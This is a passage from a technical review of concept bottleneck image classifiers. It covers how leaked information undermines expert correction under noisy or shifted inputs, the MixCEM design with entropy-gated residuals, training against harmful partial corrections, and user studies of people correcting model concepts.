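3. The oracle sets the probability to 1. This removes the "absent" vector from the mixture and fully repairs the error in the probability.
4. The "present" vector that remains still comes from the noisy photograph. The label predictor has never had to handle vectors like it, and the details it learned to use now point to the wrong species.

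The CEM represents each of the 22 concepts as a vector of 16 numbers, so its label predictor receives 352 numbers. Full correction sets all 22 concepts to their true yes-or-no values, but all 352 numbers still depend on the photograph. In the hybrid CBM, correction replaces 22 of the label predictor's 72 inputs with constants and leaves the other 50 unchanged.

Many small distortions can add up. Let $v_j(x)$ be the vector that the oracle's answer selects for concept $j$ in the clean photograph, and $v_j(\tilde{x})$ the corresponding vector in the noisy one. With a linear label predictor, noise changes the lead of "raven" over "crow" by

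$$\sum_j (w_{\text{raven},j} - w_{\text{crow},j}) \cdot \big(v_j(\tilde{x}) - v_j(x)\big).$$

If "raven" leads "crow" by 4 points and each of the 22 vectors lowers its score by 0.2 points, "raven" loses 4.4 points in total and the model answers "crow", even though every concept is right.

The first of two measurements that illustrate the process is the entropy of the concept predictions, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. Entropy was clearly higher on noisy CUB photographs than on clean ones. This supports only the part of the second step that correction repairs.

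The second measurement is the two-dimensional t-SNE map of bottleneck vectors, in which a CEM's vectors for clean and noisy photographs stay apart after full correction. On the 22-concept version of CUB, the hybrid CBM showed the same separation, while the IntCEM's noisy vectors ended up closer to its clean ones, which agrees with its better recovery. Because t-SNE keeps similar points together but does not preserve distances, the maps can't show how large the distortion is.

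The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence. After full correction, a clean photograph and its noisy copy have identical concept probabilities in a CEM and differ only in their vectors, so the vectors must account for the whole accuracy gap between 92.1% and 44.6%.

### A minimum for corrected models

Bounded intervenability, the minimum standard that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, requires a corrected model to do at least as well as a classifier that has only the expert's answers. For every set $S$ of concepts with true values $c_S$, this means

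$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\mathcal{I}(x, S, c_S)_y\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big].$$

The left side is the average probability that the corrected model gives to the true label on the test images. The right side is the average probability of the true label in the real data, given only the corrected concepts. The experiments compare accuracies, which can differ from these averages. For example, if the concepts leave a 90% chance of a raven and a 10% chance of a crow, guessing raven is right 90% of the time, but the average probability of the true label is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

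Training a separate classifier for every set of concepts is impractical when there are many concepts, so the concepts-only classifier in the table above is a single small network. It was trained on true concept values, and each value had a 0.25 probability of being hidden by replacing it with 0.5. At test time, every concept that the oracle has not yet corrected is set to 0.5. The next table compares this classifier with four models on noisy photographs from the 22-concept version of CUB as the share of corrected groups rises.

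| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM | 5.4 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 49.5 | 64.4 | 79.6 |
| ProbCBM | 4.3 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 55.1 | 72.5 | 87.8 |
| CEM | 6.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| IntCEM | 8.0 | 20.1 | 29.8 | 54.2 | 66.5 | 78.0 |
| Concepts only | 0.5 | 7.8 | 18.7 | 55.5 | 73.9 | 87.6 |

The CEM falls below the standard once the oracle has corrected 40% of the groups. With every concept corrected, using only the oracle's answers and ignoring the photograph would give almost twice the CEM's accuracy. The IntCEM ends about 10 points below the standard and the strict CBM 8 points below. The strict CBM's shortfall is not due to noise, because it ends at the same accuracy on clean photographs. Only the ProbCBM stays above the standard or within 1.5 points of it throughout.

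The true minimum is probably higher than these figures, especially when the oracle has corrected few concepts. In training, the small network usually saw about three quarters of the concept values, so it had almost no practice predicting from only one fifth of them. It can be too weak even with every value present. On CelebA, a fully corrected ProbCBM uses only the six concepts, yet it reached 63.0%, compared with 54.8% for the concepts-only classifier.

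On CUB, each species has one recorded profile, so the exact minimum accuracy can be computed without training, by counting how many species match the oracle's answers. If four equally common species match, the best guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that scores below the approximate minimum almost certainly falls short of the exact one, and a model slightly above the approximate minimum may fall short too.

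### The price of leaving out the bypass

A developer could avoid leakage poisoning by using a strict CBM, but with an incomplete concept set it is less accurate even on unshifted inputs. With 22 concepts, the strict CBM's uncorrected accuracy on clean photographs was 56.5%, about 18 points below the CEM's. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a trade-off between being accurate whichever concepts the developer has labels for and responding properly to correction on shifted inputs. The first aim requires information to bypass the concepts, and the second requires that this information do no harm when inputs shift.

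The better choice depends on how common shifted images are and how much correction they receive. If an oracle corrects every concept in every photograph, the CEM is 12.5 points more accurate than the strict CBM on clean photographs and 35.0 points less accurate on noisy ones. The strict CBM is therefore more accurate overall once more than $12.5/(12.5 + 35.0) \approx 26\%$ of the photographs are noisy. Without correction, the CEM is more accurate on both kinds, but on noisy photographs its 6.8% accuracy and the strict CBM's 5.4% are both too low to be useful.

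End-point accuracy also doesn't show how quickly a model recovers. On noisy photographs from the 112-concept version of CUB, correcting 40% of the concept groups raised accuracy to 90.3% for the IntCEM, 77.6% for the strict CBM and 68.3% for the CEM. The IntCEM has a bypass, but its training includes sequences of corrections, and here that mattered more than the poisoning. On AwA2 with 85 concepts, the strict CBM did better than the IntCEM after the same share of corrections, with 71.7% against 36.4%. No model from before 2025 was the best choice on every dataset, and the study's new design, MixCEM, is meant to fill that gap.

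### An oracle that nearly names the species

These results look less impressive because CUB and AwA2 give every image of a class the same concept profile, and in the complete versions no two classes share a profile. An oracle that corrects every concept therefore in effect reveals the class, which the concepts-only classifier identifies perfectly without the image.

The strict CBM's 98.0% accuracy on noisy CUB photographs therefore comes mostly from the oracle, and it exceeds the 71.0% the model reached on clean ones. The result shows that the label predictor can use correct concepts, but it is little evidence of whether an expert's partial knowledge would restore a failing model's accuracy.

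Low accuracy after full correction is more informative than high accuracy. The CEM still mislabeled more than half of the noisy AwA2 images after receiving 85 correct concept values that uniquely identify the animal, so its errors are hard to attribute to missing information.

A fairer measure of recovery is how much correction a model needs to regain its own uncorrected accuracy on clean images. On the 112-concept version of CUB, the strict CBM and the IntCEM reached that level after the oracle had corrected between 6 and 11 of the 28 concept groups, while the CEM needed between 11 and 17. On the 22-concept version, the strict CBM needed more than half of the seven groups, and the CEM never reached its clean accuracy. On AwA2 with 85 concepts, neither the CEM nor the IntCEM reached theirs. An expert who can correct eleven concept groups on a noisy photograph can probably also name the bird,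 so it is unclear what the model adds at that point.

Two of the datasets record concepts separately for each image, so they offer a partial check on whether the pattern depends on class-level profiles. In CIFAR-10, CLIP scored how well the text of each of 143 concepts matched each image, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted a concept as present in the half of the images with the highest scores. After full correction, the strict CBM reached 89.3% on both clean and noisy images, while the CEM reached 90.6% on clean images and 75.3% on noisy ones. The IntCEM reached 92.5% and 82.9%. The pattern holds here too, although the gaps are smaller than on the incomplete version of CUB.

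But this oracle also has unusually good information, because its answers come from CLIP's scores for the clean image. The concepts-only classifier labeled 91.3% of images correctly from those answers alone, compared with 80.8% for a standard network given the clean images. In CelebA, the attributes used as concepts also define the label, so the oracle's answers again reveal most of the label. None of the datasets resembles the arthritis X-rays, where radiologists recorded the concepts for each image and the grade is a separate judgement. The oracle's answers also don't get worse as the image gets noisier, whereas a person has to judge the concepts from the noisy image.

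### Other shifts and later experiments

Salt-and-pepper noise is a rather artificial shift, and simple image filters can remove much of it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore also shrank the test images to a quarter of their size, blurred them, or rotated and rescaled them. On the shrunken images, fully corrected CEMs and IntCEMs were up to about 20 points less accurate than MixCEM. Under noise, the gaps reached about 55 points for the CEM and 41 for the IntCEM. Poisoning thus seems to occur under other low-level shifts but may reduce accuracy less.

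They also trained models on groups of eleven handwritten digits and tested them on digits from photographs of house numbers. The task was to decide whether the digits added up to more than a certain total, and only five of the eleven served as concepts. With all five corrected, the CEM's AUROC was about 28 points below the ProbCBM's, and the IntCEM's was about 4 points below. The CEM was already hard to train on this task, so the shift explains only part of its deficit.

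The models ranked differently on TravelingBirds, where the shift makes the background misleading. The strict CBM, the ProbCBM and the hybrid CBM started with relatively high accuracy when the concept set was complete. But among the models from before 2025, only the IntCEM stayed above the concepts-only classifier at every level of correction, with both complete and incomplete concepts. Results under noise are therefore a poor guide to which model will respond best to correction when the background is misleading.

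There seem to be no exact replications, but later work supports parts of the explanation. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* tests models that predict a number rather than a class, using inputs that are equal parts data and random noise, $\tilde{x} = 0.5x + 0.5\epsilon$. Supplying the true concepts restored accuracy when the model's rule for turning concepts into a prediction had the same form as the true rule. Limiting the model to a finite set of such rules also reduced how much information from the noisy input could bypass the concepts. This evidence doesn't rely on class-level profiles or photographs, and it also suggests that the label predictor must use the concepts correctly and that the input must not be able to change the predictor much.

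Skirzyński and colleagues studied a different shift. In a synthetic task about robots, they left out one relevant concept, foot shape, and tested the models on robot types absent from training. The CEM's vectors contained the new robots' foot shape, but in a form that a predictor fitted to the training types could not use. A bypass can therefore preserve relevant information under a shift without the label predictor being able to use it.

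They also found a weakness in the ProbCBM, which had recovered well from noise. The model learns the fixed vectors for "present" and "absent" by matching them to its own concept predictions. When it cannot recognise a concept even in training, the two vectors are nearly identical, so an expert who corrects that concept changes almost nothing.

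## Model designs that keep expert correction effective

With 22 bird concepts, the CEM was accurate on clean photographs but could not recover from noise. The ProbCBM recovered fully but was 14 points less accurate on clean photographs before any correction. A model with both strengths would have to use leaked information when an image resembles the training data and ignore it otherwise. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM) to do this. Unlike CONDA, it doesn't need shifted images to adapt to.

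### How MixCEM represents a concept

MixCEM learns two vectors for each concept, $\bar{c}^{+}$ for "present" and $\bar{c}^{-}$ for "absent". These vectors are the same for every image, so they cannot carry information about any particular image. For each image $x$, the network also computes two residuals, $r^{+}(x)$ and $r^{-}(x)$, which can carry information that no concept covers. The model combines the vectors and residuals in four steps.

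1. It adds each residual to its fixed vector, and uses the two sums to predict the probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present.
2. It computes the entropy $H(\hat{p})$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 when $\hat{p} = 0.5$.
3. It shrinks the residuals according to the entropy and adds them to the fixed vectors again:

$$c^{\pm} = \bar{c}^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\, r^{\pm}(x).$$

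4. It mixes the two results as a CEM does, $\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,c^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,c^{-}$, and passes the mixture to a linear label predictor.

The factor $1 - H(\hat{p})$ gates the residual, letting most of it through when the concept prediction is confident and almost none when the prediction is close to 0.5.

Suppose one entry in the vectors for "black wing" is 2 in the fixed "present" vector and −2 in the fixed "absent" vector. For a clean photograph of a raven, the "present" residual adds useful detail and equals 1. Noise changes that residual to −3. The "absent" residual is 0 in both cases.

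| Photograph | $\hat{p}$ | Entropy | Gate | Value before correction | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.48 | 2.71 |
| Noisy | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.91 |

After correction, the noisy photograph has a value of 1.91, close to the fixed value of 2. Without the gate, the corrected values would be 3 for the clean photograph and −1 for the noisy one, so for the noisy photograph the label predictor would receive a value closer to "absent" even though the expert had confirmed the black wing.

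This only works if the model doesn't recompute the gate after a correction. An expert who confirms the concept sets $\hat{p}$ to 1. If the model recalculated the entropy from that 1, the gate would open fully and the value would be −1. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it applies the expert's answer only in the fourth step, where the answer selects $c^{+}$. That vector already contains the gate from the model's own prediction, so the correction doesn't change the gate.

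### Training, dropout and calibration

The training loss has three terms:

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda_c L_C(\hat{p}, c) + \lambda_p L_Y(f(\bar{c}), y).$$

The first two terms penalise wrong labels and wrong concepts, as in a joint CBM. The third, called the prior error, uses a $\bar{c}$ that contains only the fixed vectors selected by the true concept values. It trains the model for the case where an expert has corrected every concept and no residual gets through. Training also corrects individual concepts at random, as it does for a CEM.

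Residual dropout trains the label predictor to work when residuals are missing. During training, the model sets a concept's residuals to zero with a fixed probability, between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the dataset. At test time, it draws 50 versions of the bottleneck with different residuals missing and averages the resulting predictions.

After training, Platt scaling adjusts the model's confidence. For each concept's logit $z$, it fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(az + b)$ matches how often the concept is present in validation images. If the model is overconfident, $a$ will be below 1. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the gate falls from 0.71 to 0.31. But the validation images are unshifted, so this step cannot ensure that the model's confidence is accurate on shifted images.

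### Results under noise

The table shows MixCEM's task accuracy in per cent under the usual 10% salt-and-pepper noise. The last row shows the best result among the earlier models.

| Images and correction | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no correction | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |
| Noisy, no correction | 17.3 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
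| Clean, all concepts corrected | 99.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Noisy, all concepts corrected | 99.9 | 90.4 | 100 | 83.7 |
| Best earlier model, noisy, all corrected | 100 | 87.8 | 100 | 76.0 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues emphasise MixCEM's gains on AwA2 with nine concepts. After full correction on noisy images, MixCEM was 48.3 points more accurate than the CEM and 41.6 points more accurate than the IntCEM, but leakage poisoning affected both of those models badly on this dataset. MixCEM led the best earlier model, the residual post-hoc CBM, by about 8 points. On CUB with 22 concepts, it led the ProbCBM by less than 3 points.

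MixCEM's advantage over the ProbCBM is much larger on clean images. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the ProbCBM reached 67.1% without correction and 75.6% with full correction, while MixCEM reached 88.7% and 98.5%. A developer who expects both clean and noisy images therefore has good reason to prefer MixCEM if an expert is available. With a complete concept set, the choice of model matters less. On noisy photographs from the 112-concept version of CUB, with 40% of the concept groups corrected, MixCEM reached 90.8% and the IntCEM 90.3%.

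The gate doesn't block all information from noisy AwA2 images. A fully corrected model that got no information from the image could use only the nine concepts, and the concepts-only classifier reached 76.4% with those. MixCEM reached 83.7%, which suggests that some of the residual information survived the noise and helped. MixCEM was still 15 points less accurate than on clean images, a loss that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list among its limitations.

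MixCEM usually met the minimum standard set in its paper, with accuracy near or above that of the concepts-only classifier at every level of correction. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a small range of correction levels on CelebA. The paper attributes these exceptions to concept labels that are hard to learn, because CLIP supplied the CIFAR-10 labels and the CelebA labels were people's subjective judgements.

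Without expert correction, MixCEM was hardly more robust than the other models. On CUB with 22 concepts and 5% noise, it labelled 29.7% of photographs correctly, compared with 24.1% for the CEM, but both had scored above 74% on clean photographs. On AwA2 with nine concepts and 10% noise, it scored 16.7%, below the CEM's 17.4% and the IntCEM's 20.0%. Only small differences on CUB therefore support the claim that MixCEM is robust without an expert.

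MixCEM also kept its lead over CEMs and IntCEMs on shrunken images. On the addition task with house numbers, its AUROC after full correction was about 7 points above the IntCEM's and 3 above the ProbCBM's.

### TravelingBirds again

The 2025 study also trained the models on TravelingBirds, using sets of 112 and 22 concepts. Yellow-headed blackbirds appeared on aircraft carriers in the training photographs and in saunas in the test photographs. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models both before and after correction. Its lead over IntCEM exceeded 10 points once the oracle had corrected every concept.

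With all 112 concepts, however, the strict CBM, the ProbCBM and the hybrid CBM were more accurate than MixCEM before correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations limit how much a model can exploit the background, because it must use the same representations for birds on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. This explanation fits the strict CBM and the ProbCBM but not the hybrid CBM, whose extra values can carry any information about the image.

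The gate may also be less useful here than under noise, because a concept predictor that has learned to associate saunas with some other species may confidently predict that species' concepts, which keeps the gate open. Correction still worked well, and in both versions MixCEM stayed above the concepts-only classifier throughout, as the IntCEM did. If the concept set is complete and no expert is available, though, a strict CBM is simpler and handles misleading backgrounds better.

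### Which parts of the design help

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the main settings one at a time, mostly on CUB with 22 concepts and a quarter of the training data. They didn't test a version with the gate held fully open, so it is unclear how much the gate contributes. The closest test left out calibration, which changes the gate. Calibration helped on noisy images, especially on the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, but reduced performance on CelebA. Models without it also recovered high accuracy when corrected.

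The prior error seems to matter more. Giving it a small weight made correction less effective on both clean and noisy images, while raising the weight above 1 changed little. Correction worked even when $\lambda_c$ was zero, which removes the concept accuracy term from the loss. Without that term, $\hat{p}$ may not be a good estimate of whether the concept is present, so its entropy may not reliably indicate whether the image has shifted. Correction still raised accuracy on noisy images in this case, which suggests that much of MixCEM's benefit comes from training the label predictor to work with fixed vectors and true concepts.

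Residual dropout made little difference on CUB unless it removed every residual, which lowered accuracy before correction. On CelebA, a harder task, dropout clearly improved correction under noise. Random corrections during training helped on clean images, but less than they help a CEM, probably because the prior error already has a similar effect.

MixCEM can also use IntCEM's training method, which trains the model to select the next concept for the expert to check. This combination outperformed every other model tested on the shifted versions of CUB, and its learned order of concepts worked much better than a random one. On clean photographs with all 112 concepts, the original IntCEM with its own learned order sometimes did better.

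The extra computing time is moderate. On CUB with 112 concepts, one pass through the training data took 50 seconds, compared with 30 for the CEM and 54 for the IntCEM, and labelling an image took about 4% longer than with a CEM. The developer also has more settings to choose, although most had little effect within a reasonable range.

### Confident mistakes

The gate relies on concept predictions becoming less certain when an image comes from a shifted distribution. The evidence is that a CEM's predictions had higher average entropy on noisy CUB photographs than on clean ones. This covers only one kind of shift, and an individual prediction can still be both confident and wrong.

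Suppose noise makes the model predict "black wing" for the raven with a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.60. The entropy is 0.29, the same as for the correct prediction of 0.95, so the gate stays at 0.71. When the expert confirms the black wing, the value becomes $2 - 0.71 \times 3 \approx -0.14$. The correction fixes the probability but leaves a distorted vector about halfway between "present" and "absent".

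Such errors occur even on ordinary photographs. In the groove-billed ani example of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, four of the five concept predictors gave near-certain predictions about whether the bird had grey legs, two yes and two no. Two predictions were therefore badly wrong, yet MixCEM's formula would pass more than 80% of the residual for all four. Comparing several predictors' outputs would reveal this problem, which can't be detected from the entropy of a single predictor.

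Entropy can also be low because a concept is rare, even when the image is unfamiliar. The rarest CUB concepts each occur in 10 of the 200 species. If noise destroyed all evidence about one of them, a well-calibrated predictor would fall back on this frequency and output 0.05. The entropy would again be 0.29 and the gate would be mostly open, even though the prediction used no information from the image.

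A shifted image can still be easy to read. The poster by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives a flying chicken as an example of an unusual input, next to a noisy but understandable X-ray. Given a sharp photograph of a flying chicken, the model might predict concepts with high confidence while the residuals encode a combination of features that was absent from the label predictor's training data. A test of the gate would have to compare predicted entropy with the actual distortion of the residual for each concept, under several kinds of shift.

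Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if a shift makes a concept unreadable to the expert as well, nobody can correct it, and some distorted information may still reach the label predictor. They leave it to future work to find a way to block this information without knowing the concept's true value.

### Declining to answer

A model could instead detect a shifted image and refuse to rely on its prediction. GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, include a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues excluded GlanceNets from their comparison because they offer no way to make expert correction work on images the detector has flagged.

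If a radiologist can take over the whole case when a GlanceNet refuses to predict, the warning may be more useful than a doubtful label, and the radiologist spends no time on concepts. If experts can supply some concepts but not the final answer, refusing gives up accuracy that correction could have restored, such as the 83.7% MixCEM reached on noisy AwA2 images. A GlanceNet also depends on its detector to flag the shift, so, like MixCEM, it can fail on an unfamiliar image that it treats as normal.

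### Spreading one correction to other concepts

Experts rarely have time to check every concept, so some designs try to get more from each answer. Stochastic CBMs, from Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), learn how the errors in concept predictions go together. They treat the concept logits as draws from a joint normal distribution. When an expert corrects concept $a$, the expected logit of concept $b$ becomes

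$$\mu_b + \frac{\Sigma_{ab}}{\Sigma_{aa}}\,(\ell_a - \mu_a),$$

where $\mu$ are the predicted means, $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances, and $\ell_a$ is the corrected logit.

Suppose a noisy photograph of a raven gives a mean logit of −0.5 for "black wing" and −0.3 for "black beak", with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If the expert confirms the black wing and the model sets its logit to 2, the expected logit for the beak rises to $-0.3 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 1.7$. This corresponds to an increase in probability from about 43% to 85%, even though the expert didn't check the beak.

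This should help under noise, because ravens still have black beaks in grainy photographs. It may do harm under a concept-level shift. Male common blackbirds have black wings and yellow beaks, so at a site full of them, each correct answer about a wing could make the beak prediction worse. The 2025 study did not include stochastic CBMs, so there is no direct comparison with MixCEM under shift.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends this approach to incomplete concept sets. Any residual that lets image information bypass the concepts could fail under a shift, as it does in a hybrid CBM, so this design needs the same tests on noisy images with corrected concepts.

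### Training for corrections that are only partial

MixCEM's prior error rewards predicting the right label when every concept is correct. In real use, most corrections cover only some of the concepts, and a model that is accurate once all of them are corrected may do badly before then. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studied this problem on unshifted data. Part of the paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, revises the case for leakage that he made earlier the same year.

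Espinosa Zarlenga argued that a leaky model can remain correctable if corrections don't destroy the leaked information and training encourages a harmless form of leakage. The two conditions meant to identify harmless leakage are that the extra values contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and that information about each known concept stays in that concept's own value.

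Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions do not make correction safe. They construct examples that meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, yet correcting a concept still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. Correction can backfire when two errors cancel. Suppose the label depends on the product of a concept value and an extra value, each either 1 or −1. If both are wrong, the product is still right, and correcting only the concept makes it wrong.

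They then trained hybrid CBMs on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts, using concept labels recorded for each photograph. For each model, they simulated corrections in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point was higher than before the first correction.

| Training | Change in loss after full correction | Largest increase during partial correction | Harmful orders | Task accuracy without correction |
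|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully corrected case plus penalty for harmful steps | not given | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |
| Fully corrected case only | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| No special training | 0.0198 | not given | not given | 77.9% |

Training for the fully corrected case made full correction helpful on average, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, correction was still harmful at some point. This percentage counts any increase in loss, however small, and the maximum increase averaged only 0.0054. The harm was greater when the chosen concepts explained less of the label, both here and in simulated data.

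The remedy is to penalise each step that makes things worse. If $\ell_S$ is the loss after the expert has corrected the concepts in $S$, the new penalty is the average over random sets and next concepts $i$ of

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big).$$

The penalty is 0.03 if correcting a third concept raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.43, and zero if the loss falls. It changes the label predictor and the extra values but not the concept predictions, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by distorting them. The penalty cut the largest increase in loss by about 93% and had almost no effect on task accuracy.

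Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm to a shift that the correction itself creates. Overwriting a few concepts while leaving the extra values unchanged produces combinations that were absent from the label predictor's training. Noisy images can also produce unfamiliar combinations, so partial correction could well be riskier on them, but the study didn't test shifted inputs. It also didn't test MixCEM, which is trained with random corrections and so has some exposure to partial correction. On CUB and AwA2, MixCEM's accuracy under noise rose steadily as the oracle corrected more groups, but those figures are averages over random orders, so some orders could still do harm.

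Reducing leakage is another way to make partial correction more predictable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the information that passes through the concept values. In its tests, accuracy rose with every group of concepts corrected, while ordinary joint CBMs became less accurate partway through. A developer can also check for leakage before choosing a model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) proposes two scores, one for excess information about the label and one for excess information about other concepts, and finds that both strongly predict how a model responds to correction. If the concept set is incomplete, however, removing leakage also removes information that the model needs on clean images. MixCEM was designed to avoid this loss.

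## Correction by people who make mistakes

An oracle fixes every wrong concept it is asked about and leaves right ones unchanged. People are less reliable at both. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), people correcting a bird classifier's concepts changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones.

If a share $w$ of the concept values is wrong, correction at these rates fixes a share $0.33w$ of all values and spoils $0.05(1-w)$. This makes the values more accurate overall only if $w$ is above about 13%. A distribution shift usually raises $w$, so imperfect correction could help more on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones, if people can still read the concepts.

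### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues analysed answers from 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people sorted CUB photographs into two species of sparrow. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. Some worked alone, and the rest had help from a six-concept CBM that was right on eight of the ten items. The table gives the people's accuracy in per cent.

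| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts, with correction | 83 | 83 |

People who could correct the concepts were at most one percentage point more accurate than people who could only see them, and the best groups were only 3 points more accurate than the model alone, which scored 80%. About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Excluding these people, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label ($p = 0.049$). This difference may arise because people who choose to correct concepts are more careful, though the same exclusion made no difference for the emails.

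The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are partly a matter of opinion. People changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, which raises the break-even point to about 29%. They were no more accurate on emails where they had changed a concept (82%) than on the others (83%). For the sparrows, accuracy was 88% where people had changed a concept and 79% where they had not.

Even the people who used correction on the sparrows ended up agreeing with the model on 35% of the items it had mislabeled. The conditions were also favourable, since Bogani and colleagues picked photographs that clearly showed all six concepts, checked the recorded values by hand, and used no shifted inputs.

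### Playing cards with a different design

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing real people under shift. In the study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a CBM whose concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. For half of the players, the model had been trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the game. People can read either design, so this is a low-level shift that leaves the expert's abilities intact.

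The mismatched model got 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves right, compared with 99.8% and 98.9% for a model trained on the right cards. (Elsewhere the paper gives 96.4% as the accuracy on moves, apparently confusing the two measures.) Among players who could correct the mismatched model and had no other aids, those who corrected it chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the well-matched model, players who made corrections did worse than those who didn't, choosing the right move 83.8% of the time compared with 86.6%.

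As one would hope, correction seems to help when the model has made mistakes. But each of the eight groups had only 13 players, and the players chose whether to correct anything. Across both models, the difference between players who made corrections and those who could have but didn't was not significant ($p = 0.195$). Bogani and colleagues also criticise the sliders that players had to use for yes-or-no facts, because intermediate settings are hard to interpret.

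Furby and colleagues ran a second study with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin photographs with a CBM that was right on 70% of them. Seven participants changed concepts, 93 times in total, but about half of these changes looked like experiments to see how the model's output would change. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. The changes mostly maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but the model's diagnoses didn't generally improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that the label predictor relies on different concepts from the ones doctors care about. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its photographs came from the same collection as the training data.

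### Unsure answers

People often know that they are unsure, and a CBM that accepts probabilities could let them say so. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), 89 people each described two bird photographs. For each of the 28 concept groups, they marked the plausible answers and gave each a probability, which produced 4,984 responses. Collins and colleagues used these responses to correct CEMs. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others made a correct prediction wrong.

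A person's honest answer can make a CBM's output worse if it is less certain than the prediction it replaces. Suppose a strict CBM correctly predicts "black wing" with a probability of 0.95, and the concept's weight is 4 points higher for "raven" than for "crow". A person who can see only part of the wing enters 0.7. Raven's lead over crow falls by $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ point, even though the person was right that the wing was probably black.

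The crowdworkers who labeled CUB marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and someone also has to turn these words into numbers. Collins and colleagues found that task accuracy sometimes changed dramatically with the number they chose for "probably" and with how they spread the uncertainty over the other answers. If "probably black" means 0.7 for black and 0.3 for each of nine other colours, the probabilities add up to 3.4, which implies that the wing has more than three colours. Accuracy was higher when they spread the uncertainty over only a few plausible colours.

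The people in the study also tended to give probabilities that were too extreme, and a few were badly calibrated. Training on graded concept labels made the models more tolerant of uncertain answers, up to a point. Collins and colleagues describe this as robustness to distribution shift, but the shift was in how uncertain the answers were, and the photographs were ordinary.

### Wrong answers

Even a careful expert rarely gets every concept in a long list right. Someone who judges each of CUB's 28 concept groups correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of them right for only $0.95^{28} \approx 24\%$ of birds. The predicted label may still be correct despite some of these errors, depending on the label predictor's weights.

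A wrong correction reduces accuracy more when the label follows the concepts more closely. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that responded more to correct values also lost more accuracy when the values were wrong, and that on CUB a CEM gained less from correct values than an ordinary CBM did. This complicates the case for strict bottlenecks under noise. They recover fully with an oracle because the label then depends only on the expert's values, but this also means that nothing in the image can make up for the expert's mistakes. A bypass could reduce the effect of a mistake on a clear photograph, but on a noisy one it may itself carry misleading information.

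### Choosing which concept to ask about

Experts' time is expensive, so it matters which concepts they check. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to use the model's uncertainty to choose them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection rules. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, this rule halved the task error after 12 corrections, while a random order needed 43. The saving was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of concepts, as the rule needed 7 groups and a random order needed 11.

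Another rule also considers what the answer would do to the label. It scores concept $j$ by

$$s_j = (1-\hat{c}_j)\,D(\hat{y}_{j=0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_j\,D(\hat{y}_{j=1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}),$$

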